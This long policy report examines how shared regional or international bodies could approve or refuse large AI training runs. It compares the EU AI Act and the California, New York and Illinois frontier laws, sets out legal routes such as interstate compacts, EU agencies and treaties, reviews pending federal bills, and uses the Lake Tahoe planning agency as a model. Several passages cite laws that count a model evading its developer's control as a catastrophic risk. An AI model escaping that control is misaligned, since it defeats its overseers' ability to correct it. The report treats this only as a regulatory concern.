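# Regional and International Bodies with Power to Approve AI Training: Institutional Designs

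## What an approval body is and how it differs from existing AI regulation

An approval body for AI training is a public authority, shared by several countries or by several states within one country, whose permission a developer needs before starting a large training run. It can approve, refuse or suspend a run, or attach conditions to it. No such body appears to exist. The European Union and three US states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but under all four laws a developer that has met its reporting and safety duties may begin training without asking for approval.

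### Large training runs and the case for deciding early

A training run is one continuous or staged computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers (often called weights) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Regulators measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies, and the most important thresholds in current law are 10^25 and 10^26. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of a capable AI processor, would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand such chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and several weeks in practice, since chips in a large cluster rarely run at their peak.

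Only a handful of firms have the computers, expertise and money to train frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which as of May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts are probably low, because they rely on outside estimates and several leading developers publish no figures. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An approval body with a 10^26 FLOP threshold would therefore have few cases at first, but could have many more within a few years.

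The main reason to decide before a training run, rather than wait and examine the finished model, is that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Staff may use it inside the company, thieves may copy the weights, and the model may act outside the limits its developer set. A rule that applies only at release comes too late for these cases. Legislators already accept part of this argument. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in its definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from internal use. Officials may also find it much harder to refuse approval after training, when the developer would lose everything it has spent on the run, than before, when it would lose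 only a plan.

Officials cannot test a model before it is trained, so they would have to base their decision on the planned size of the run, the developer's security and record, and test results from earlier or smaller models. Size is an imperfect guide to danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered, or more so. His objection applies at least as strongly to a permit system based on compute.

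OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. US federal policy then moved away from regulation. It moved partly back in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models, but the executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme, under which companies may give the government access before deployment. That whole debate concerned the release of models that developers had already trained.

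### Four levels of public power

Public authorities can hold more or less power over an activity, and it helps to separate four levels.

At the lowest level, an authority *receives notice*. Someone must tell the authority about an activity, but the activity does not depend on the authority's answer. For example, Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's criteria for the most capable class, or after the developer knows that it will.

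An authority with more power can demand tests. Under Article 92, for example, the European Commission may evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and may ask for access to it, including its source code.

The next level is the power to suspend an activity that has already begun. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. This power covers the model's sale and supply but does not extend to the training run.

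Under *prior approval*, an activity is unlawful until an authority permits it. In the United States, for example, a company may not build a commercial nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has issued a permit or licence.

Requiring prior approval is a significant step beyond allowing suspension, because it shifts the burden of delay to the developer. Officials who can only suspend an activity must first learn of the problem, gather evidence and justify an order, and the activity continues in the meantime. Under prior approval, the developer must wait for officials to decide, unless the law treats their silence as consent. But if developers had to give a month's notice of every large training run, and an authority could suspend a run during that month, the effect would resemble a permit system with a short deadline.

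### What the permission covers

An approval body can approve a training run or a developer. Approval of a training run covers one computation of a stated size in a stated place, so a developer planning a successor model must apply again. Approval of a developer works more like a banking licence. Officials examine the company's competence and security, and the company may then train many models. This saves work for both the company and the officials, but the officials learn little about any particular run.

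A permit for a *data centre* covers the building and its machines, so it would affect anyone who rents them, but the operator may not know what its customers are computing. S.B. 1047 would have addressed this by requiring operators of computing clusters to carry out "know-your-customer" checks. Approval of a *finished model* gives officials the best evidence because they can test the model itself, but by then the weights exist and somebody can use or steal them.

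A legislature could combine developer licensing with approval of individual training runs, for instance by requiring licensed developers to get separate permission only for runs above a high threshold. As this report uses the term, an approval body must at least be able to approve or refuse individual runs.

### Planning, general rules and individual decisions

An approval body has *approval power*, which lets it decide on individual applications, and may also hold powers that go beyond single cases. *Planning power* lets it set limits for a whole region, such as a ceiling on the computing capacity that developers may devote to training or on the number of very large runs in a year. *Ordinance power* lets it adopt binding general rules, called ordinances when a local or regional authority makes them. An ordinance might require every applicant proposing a training run above 10^26 FLOP to submit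 a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

Land use shows how the three fit together. A regional plan sets how much can be built in a valley, an ordinance limits the height of houses near the shore, and a permit allows one owner to build one house. Without permits, the plan is hard to enforce against any particular builder. If officials issue permits with no plan or ordinance to follow, they have to decide case by case, and applicants will reasonably ask why a neighbour got a different answer.

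Existing AI regulators have limited power to make rules. Under the New York statute, the state's new AI office may adopt implementing rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The European Commission must adjust the EU compute threshold when technology makes that necessary. Neither has planning power over training or the power to decide whether individual runs may proceed.

### The EU AI Act

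The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, and that deadline can fall before training starts. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that this is because developers allocate computing resources well in advance and so can foresee crossing the threshold.

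Early notice does not give the Commission a veto. A developer may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and training may continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission rejects it, the additional duties apply. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

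These duties do apply during training. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the first large pre-training run, and that risk assessment and cybersecurity must cover the whole lifecycle. But the Act is tied to the EU market. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A company that trained a very large model purely for its own research, with no plan to offer it or services built on it in Europe, would have a good argument that the Act did not apply. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about theft or loss of control.

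The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes escalating powers for the AI Office, the Commission department in charge, to demand documents, evaluate models and request corrective measures. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed 9 billion euros. The EU therefore combines notice, testing, power over market access and large fines.

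Staffing is the weaker point. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most powerful models as small, and cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. A permit system would put more pressure on such an office, because every late decision would delay a training run.

### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws are very similar. All of them cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model. California's law, S.B. 53, is already in force. The New York and Illinois laws have been enacted but do not take effect until 1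 January 2027.

The three laws differ mainly in auditing, deadlines and penalties. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly independent audit as the Illinois law's main addition to what the other two require. The table is based on the statutory text for New York, the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for Illinois, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the CSIS comparison for California.

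| Law | Outside testing or audit | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission may evaluate the model | 2 to 15 days by severity, under a voluntary code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Christoph; CSIS |
| California S.B. 53 | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | Future of Privacy Forum; CSIS |
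| New York RAISE Act | Optional; developer discloses whether it used any | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | New York State Senate |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Illinois General Assembly |

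Under the New York and Illinois laws, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is in substance a duty to notify the state about the company, though it resembles prior approval of training. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its principal owners and its contact persons. The developer does not describe any training run or submit safety evidence, and neither law gives officials the power to reject a complete statement because they consider a model dangerous. The specific penalty for failing to file is 1,000 dollars a day plus any unpaid fees, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run.

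The Illinois audit goes further than anything in the other two states, but it is not an approval requirement. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework, and reports afterwards. A bad report may lead to a lawsuit by the attorney general, but the act does not make any training run conditional on a good one. Illinois also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities and counties, including Chicago, could not set up their own permit systems.

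None of the four laws requires developers to get permission before training a model, partly because the subject is new and partly because of political choices. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains that requirement. CSIS also says that the most demanding state proposals failed and that the laws that passed stay close to what companies already do. Requiring approval before training would go much further than S.B. 1047, which failed.

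### Why one state or country might not suffice

A single government could require prior approval by itself, but one reason to share the power is that the risks cross borders. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can spread beyond the country where a developer trained the model, and stolen weights can be copied anywhere. People in a neighbouring country bear part of the danger but have no say in the permit.

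The other problem is leakage, the movement of a regulated activity to places outside the regulator's authority. A training run needs chips and electricity, and a developer can get both in another jurisdiction. If one state required permits and its neighbour did not, the same company could carry out the run in the neighbouring state, with the same staff directing it remotely.

How often developers would move is uncertain. The state laws are too recent and too light to provide evidence, and companies also care about power supply, construction times and access to customers. Regulators in a large market have some power over developers wherever they train. Crowell & Moring notes that the three state laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect covers every major frontier developer in the world. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier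 AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws together a de facto national standard.

That kind of influence works well for disclosure, because a company can publish one document for all its markets at little extra cost. It is less suited to controlling training. A state can threaten to close its market to a model trained without permission, but the threat is weak against a developer that intends to keep the model in-house, and the state can act on it only after the run. To stop a run before it starts, an authority needs power over the developer or the place where the computers are. Several governments acting together would cover more of those places, but developers could still move training to any country or state that stayed out.

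## The legal instrument that gives the body binding power

Governments that want to share an approval body need a legal instrument that creates it and makes its decisions binding. US states can use an interstate compact, a binding agreement between states. The European Union can set up an agency by regulation, and countries without such shared institutions need a treaty. The choice of instrument affects whether a refusal binds a developer directly and how easily a member can leave after a decision it dislikes.

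| Route | Who adopts it | Whom decisions bind | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate compact | Each member state's legislature; in some cases Congress must also consent | Companies directly, if the compact gives the agency that power | As the compact provides; if it has no exit clause, usually by repealing its own law |
| EU agency | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Companies directly, within limits set by the Court of Justice | Only by leaving the EU |
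| Treaty organisation | National governments, which sign and then ratify | Usually governments, which must pass laws to bind companies | As the treaty provides, usually after a period of notice |

### Interstate compacts and the consent of Congress

To make a compact, the states agree on a text and each legislature passes it as a statute. The text is then both a law and a contract. It overrides conflicting laws of the member states, and a member can sue another that breaks it. About 200 compacts were in force in 2019. Most deal with matters such as boundaries, rivers, transport and professional licences, but a few, such as those for Lake Tahoe and the Delaware River basin, have created agencies that can refuse permission to private parties.

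The Compact Clause of the US Constitution forbids a state to enter into "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), the Supreme Court has read the clause as targeting agreements "tending to the increase of political power in the States" at the expense of federal supremacy, although its literal wording covers every agreement between states. In that case, Virginia challenged a boundary that the two states had agreed on ninety years earlier, arguing that Congress had never consented. The Court found that Congress had accepted the boundary by relying on it for decades, for instance when it drew judicial districts. Congress can therefore consent implicitly, and it can do so after the states have acted.

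The Supreme Court applied this test to a working agency in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978). A group of states had, without the consent of Congress, created a commission to coordinate their taxation of large companies. Companies facing its audits sued. The Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. It noted that the member states had gained no powers they would otherwise have lacked, and that the commission's rules took effect only in states that adopted them. Any state could also withdraw at any time. But the Court said that a compact's potential effect on federal supremacy matters, even if it has not yet caused a conflict.

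In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), the Court held that Congress's consent can turn a compact between states into federal law, which gives federal courts final authority to interpret it. The case concerned a prisoner in Pennsylvania who was fighting his transfer to New Jersey under a compact on prisoners who face charges in another state. That compact counted as federal law because Congress had authorised such agreements in advance and could have legislated on the subject itself.

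### Whether an AI training compact would need consent

A requirement that developers get a permit for training runs might not, by itself, give the member states any new power, since each state could try to pass one alone. But an agency that could refuse permits would differ from the tax commission because its refusals would bind developers without any further act by a state. If the agency decided by majority vote, it could also block a run in a state whose own representative had voted to approve it. The members would have handed over sovereign power, which the states in *U.S. Steel* had not done.

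The federal interest is also stronger. Frontier training is part of interstate and foreign commerce, depends on export-controlled chips, and produces models with military uses. A group of states that controlled most of the country's training capacity could in effect set national policy on all of this, which is close to the danger the Court described in 1893.

A compact may still be valid without congressional consent. The Supreme Court appears never to have struck down a compact between states solely because Congress had not consented. Congress has also passed no law on who may train a model, so states could argue that a compact would not obstruct any federal policy. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact is a practical precedent. Its commission has for years approved life insurance and similar products for sale in the member states without congressional consent.

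The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact shows the risk of creating an agency by compact without congressional approval. In *Amica Life Insurance Co. v. Wertz* (2020), an insurer relied on a standard from the compact's commission that let it deny claims for suicide during the first two years of a policy, although a Colorado statute allowed only one year. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state legislature could not give an interstate agency the power to override Colorado statutes, at least where Congress had not approved the compact. If states created a body to approve AI training in the same way, a developer refused permission for a training run could make a similar argument in each member state.

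An AI training compact with a binding veto would therefore probably need congressional consent, and its drafters would be unwise to proceed without it. A weaker version might not need consent if the states passed identical permit laws, kept the final decision for themselves and shared only an advisory technical office. This design would be fairly safe legally under *U.S. Steel*, but one state could approve a training run that all the others thought too dangerous.

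### What consent would and would not protect

Congress's consent would remove the Compact Clause objection and, under *Cuyler*, make the compact federal law. The compact would then prevail over member states' laws and constitutions, which would solve the problem in *Wertz*. Courts would also be much less likely to strike it down for burdening trade with other states, because Congress can authorise burdens that states may not impose alone. A president could not set the compact aside by executive order.

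Congressional consent would not protect the agency against claims that it had violated free speech, due process or other constitutional rights. Congress could also change its mind after consenting. In *Pennsylvania v. Wheeling and Belmont Bridge Co.* (1856), the Supreme Court held that a compact approved by Congress did not limit Congress's later power over commerce. Congress can attach conditions to its consent, and for an AI compact it might require a federal seat on the agency's board or an exemption for military training runs.

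Explicit consent to a compact also takes as much political effort as an ordinary law. Both houses of Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. President Franklin Roosevelt vetoed consent to a compact on the Republican River in 1942, and the states had to try again.

### Leaving a compact

In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that New Jersey could withdraw from a compact with no exit clause over New York's objection. The two states had used the compact to create the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor in 1953, with the consent of Congress, to fight corruption in the hiring of dockworkers. The Court relied on the ordinary rule that either party may end a contract that calls for ongoing performance with no end date, and on the principle that states do not permanently give up sovereign power unless they clearly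 agree to. The ruling does not extend to compacts that fix boundaries, divide water or transfer property.

An AI training compact would fall under this rule because its members would share a continuing regulatory power. Without a withdrawal clause, a state with many data centres could leave as soon as the agency refused to approve a training run it wanted to host. The drafters could require long notice, perhaps two years, and keep existing permits and suspensions in force during the notice period. But the Court upheld the tax commission without congressional consent partly because its members were free to withdraw, so making withdrawal harder would strengthen the argument that Congress must approve the compact.

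### An EU agency and the limits on its discretion

An EU training authority would begin with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would then adopt it as a regulation. In most areas the Council needs the votes of 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. A few governments could therefore vote against the regulation and still be subject to the authority.

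The regulation would need a legal basis in the EU treaties, most likely Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the working of the internal market and is the main basis of the AI Act. Article 114 fits models that developers plan to sell in several countries. It fits models trained purely for research less well, although the EU could argue that differing national permit rules would distort competition between places to train. The treaties leave national security to the member states, so the authority would probably have no power over training for a country's own defence.

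EU law also limits how much discretion legislators can give to an agency. The rule comes from *Meroni v. High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two other bodies run a scheme to even out scrap metal prices, and an Italian steelmaker challenged a payment demand under it. The Court of Justice annulled the demand. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use courts can review, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making economic policy.

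The Court applied this doctrine to a modern agency in 2014. EU legislation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban or restrict short selling, in which traders bet that a price will fall, if it threatened financial stability. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion, but the Court disagreed because the legislation tightly confined the power. ESMA could act only against a defined type of threat with cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies, and its measures lapsed after three months unless it renewed them. The judgment matters for a training authority because it confirms that an EU agency can, in some circumstances, give orders directly to private companies.

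An agency could probably refuse a run because the developer lacked a security control that the regulation required. Its legal case would be weaker if it refused because the danger outweighed the likely benefit to science and the economy, since it would be choosing between public goals. The EU's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft designs itself, but it works from detailed technical standards developed over decades. No comparable standards exist for judging in advance whether a training run is safe. If the regulation used vague criteria for lack of better ones, the agency would have the kind of wide discretion that *Meroni* forbids.

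Planning power would be even harder to delegate, because an agency that set a yearly ceiling on training compute across the EU would be making economic policy fairly directly. Binding general rules would also normally have to come from the legislators or the Commission, with the agency preparing drafts.

The simplest solution is to separate the technical assessment from the final decision. For many new drugs, the European Medicines Agency does the assessment and the Commission grants or refuses marketing authorisation. The EU does something similar with failing banks. In a 2024 judgment on Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, the Court of Justice held that the binding act was the Commission's endorsement of the rescue plan, not an EU agency's decision to adopt it. A training authority could likewise assess applications and leave the final decision to the Commission. Legislators could also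 give the whole task to the AI Office, which avoids the same delegation problem because it is part of the Commission. Either design would expose the decision more to politics.

A member state cannot leave an EU agency on its own. It can try to persuade the EU to amend or repeal the regulation that established the agency, or it can leave the Union under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, which normally takes two years from notice. An EU authority would therefore be much harder for a dissatisfied member to leave than an agency created by a compact.

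### A treaty organisation

Governments create a treaty organisation by negotiating and signing a treaty, which each then ratifies under its own constitution. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so California could not join such an organisation by itself.

Treaties usually bind governments, so if an international body refused to approve a training run, the country where the developer planned to carry it out would have to stop it under its own law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court considered an International Court of Justice ruling that US courts must reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican prisoners. The United States had a treaty obligation to comply, but the Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind Texas because Congress had not made it enforceable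 in domestic law. A developer in the United States could likewise ignore a refusal from an international AI body unless Congress had passed a law to enforce it.

Treaty drafters can require members to pass such a law before the body begins work. They can also give companies a direct relationship with the body. In seabed mining, for example, a company signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, but a member state must still sponsor and supervise the company.

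Most modern treaties include a withdrawal clause. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, a country must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that the parties may not withdraw, unless they intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. This is the reverse of the presumption in *New York v. New Jersey*. The difference may be smaller in practice, because no international court can force a powerful government to keep cooperating.

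### The executive order on state AI laws

In the United States, a compact would also have to survive pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, and courts may also find pre-emption implied, for example where a company cannot obey both laws or where the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

President Trump opened the current dispute with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband programme. The order does not invalidate any state law. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority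 to invalidate state laws, and he is right that a president needs a power from Congress or the Constitution to displace them.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement making a related argument, that a federal regulatory scheme would impliedly pre-empt a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency lacks the authority to pre-empt state law. No court has settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the Colorado law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled.

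Federal pressure can help defeat a state bill without a legal ruling. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February 2026 to oppose a state bill on frontier models. The bill, which would have required only safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. A compact would be more exposed to such pressure than a single state's bill, because every founding member has to pass the same text and losing one important state could make the agreement pointless.

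### The FRONTIER Act

The most important bill for a compact is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and register with the Department of Commerce. The very largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the department, to assess their safety measures continuously. As in New York and Illinois, registration would not give officials a general power to refuse a developer.

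The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, including weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks and a model evading control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

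The Secretary would usually begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the order can come first. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has thirty days from the request to decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can follow it with a final order of 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. It cannot challenge a provisional order there until the Secretary issues the final one, unless the claim is constitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if the violation is wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

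This is a strong power to suspend, but it is not prior approval. Officials could rarely show an imminent risk before a run had begun. The bill also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, so a developer could argue that the power does not cover a run still below 10^26 operations. The definition of a frontier developer supports the opposite reading, because it includes a company that has only "initiated" the training of such a model.

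Section 9 would be a more direct obstacle to a compact. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Auditing expressly includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "approval as a condition of" training a model. A court would probably find a state permit system pre-empted because the text mentions approvals for training so plainly, though member states might argue that the provision covers only outside checks on compliance and not the permit itself.

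States could not escape this rule by joining a compact without Congress's consent, because the compact would still be state law. If Congress had consented, courts would have to reconcile two federal laws, and the bill does not mention compacts. Any later act of consent should therefore say explicitly that it prevails over section 9. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, such as land-use and electricity rules. These would control where data centres go and how much power they use, but would not involve assessing the model.

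If the July text became law, no US authority would require approval before training, and states could not impose such a requirement themselves. The July text sets no time limit on pre-emption, whereas an earlier bipartisan draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have limited it to three years. The bar on states may change, because on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A permit requirement looks more protective than a reporting duty, but whether it survived would depend largely on how the new text defines "more protective" and who applies that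 definition.

### The Sanders-Casar bill and Anthropic's draft

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something closer to an approval body, though only a national one. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison.

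Accounts of the bill, H.R. 10538, differ on whether it would require permission to train. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) mentions federal approval only for deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies would need authorisation to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes credentials that would allow a laboratory to work on "advanced" AI, with the head of the new department setting and adjusting the threshold.

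The last two accounts suggest a licence for developers, combined with approval of finished models. Neither describes a decision on each training run, which an approval body in the strict sense would need to make. The new department might add one through its rules. The sponsors' summary does not mention pre-emption. If the bill left state law alone, a compact could in principle coexist with the federal licence, but courts might find a conflict if the compact agency refused what the department had allowed. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so a national permit could later become part of a treaty system.

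Anthropic has circulated a more cautious draft among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and accept regular outside evaluation. The government could halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control, and only if that harm was on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a halt, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order.

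Anthropic's draft differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in letting the developer keep working until the department has persuaded a judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can stop the work first, and the developer must then challenge the order. Requiring a judge's approval first protects companies better against mistaken or politically motivated orders, but makes it harder to respond quickly when a model is already out of control. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Whether it would override a state law requiring a training permit depends on wording that Anthropic has not made public.

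### Prospects after the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

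These majorities, though large, are too small to impose a permit system over a president's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The same thresholds apply to Congress's consent to a compact.

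The FRONTIER Act, which combines audits with a power to suspend, has a better chance of passing. It has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. It also lists a planned bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. Like the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend, this power would apply after something had already gone wrong.

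The states have more room to act. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments, and they suggest that states may move faster than Congress. Even so, there appears to be no published proposal for an interstate compact on AI training. The closest equivalent is a task force of state legislators that shares ideas on AI policy but has no legal powers. Future Caucus, a nonprofit network of younger lawmakers, runs the task force, and one of the task force's co-chairs is Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel, Fiefia defended state authority over subjects such as children's safety and fraud. But he said the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines,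 which are the risks a training compact would exist to control.

States that did want a compact could reduce the risk of implied pre-emption by having it accept a federal training permit in place of its own, provided that the federal review was at least as strict. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes similar clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws, which let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. In California and New York these clauses apply only to incident reporting, while Illinois extends them to safety frameworks and audits. Such a clause would not protect the compact from an express ban like section 9, but a court would have less reason to find that the compact obstructed federal policy.

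## How compact agencies turn plans into permits

Compact agencies have granted and refused permits for more than sixty years, though never for AI training. The most complete model is the Tahoe Regional Planning Agency, which California and Nevada share. It controls building around Lake Tahoe, on their border, and can make plans, pass ordinances and approve projects. Two river commissions in the eastern United States have a narrower power over projects that use water, and one of them has ruled on a large data centre.

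### From the condition of the lake to a single building

California and Nevada created the Tahoe agency in 1969 and rewrote its compact in 1980, because building around the lake was damaging the water and the landscape. The revised compact, printed in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-551* (1980), sets out four successive steps.

The agency first adopts "environmental threshold carrying capacities". Each is a standard needed to preserve a significant natural, scenic, recreational, educational or scientific value of the region, or to protect public health and safety. The standards must cover at least air quality, water quality, soil, vegetation and noise. These thresholds describe the condition that the lake and its surroundings must be in, whereas a compute threshold would set the size above which somebody needs a permit.

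The agency then writes a regional plan that will achieve and maintain those standards. The plan has parts on land use, transport, conservation, recreation and public services, and each part needs a timetable. The land-use part sets what people may build and where, and can cap population density.

Ordinances turn the plan into binding rules on matters such as sewage, tree removal, piers and the grading of slopes. These rules are minimum standards, so a city or county may set stricter ones. The agency must also list by ordinance the activities that are too minor to need its approval. A compute threshold would serve the same purpose in a permit system for AI training.

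The last step is the permit: with a few exceptions, mostly for existing casinos, nobody may carry out a "project" in the region without the agency's approval. A project is any activity, public or private, that may substantially affect the region's natural resources. The agency may approve a project only after finding in writing, on substantial evidence, that the project complies with the plan and the ordinances and will not cause the region to exceed its environmental standards. A project with significant environmental effects also needs an impact statement, on which the public has at least 60 days to comment. An approval lapses after three years if the owner has not started building. Breaking the rules can cost $5,000, plus up to $5,000 for each day the violation continues.

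This chain solves a problem of proof. One new house has almost no measurable effect on a large lake, so an official who had to show that it would harm the water would nearly always lose. Under the compact, the official only has to show that the house breaks a rule, which the agency has already justified by the combined effect of many houses. Owners also benefit because they can read the rules before they buy land or hire an architect.

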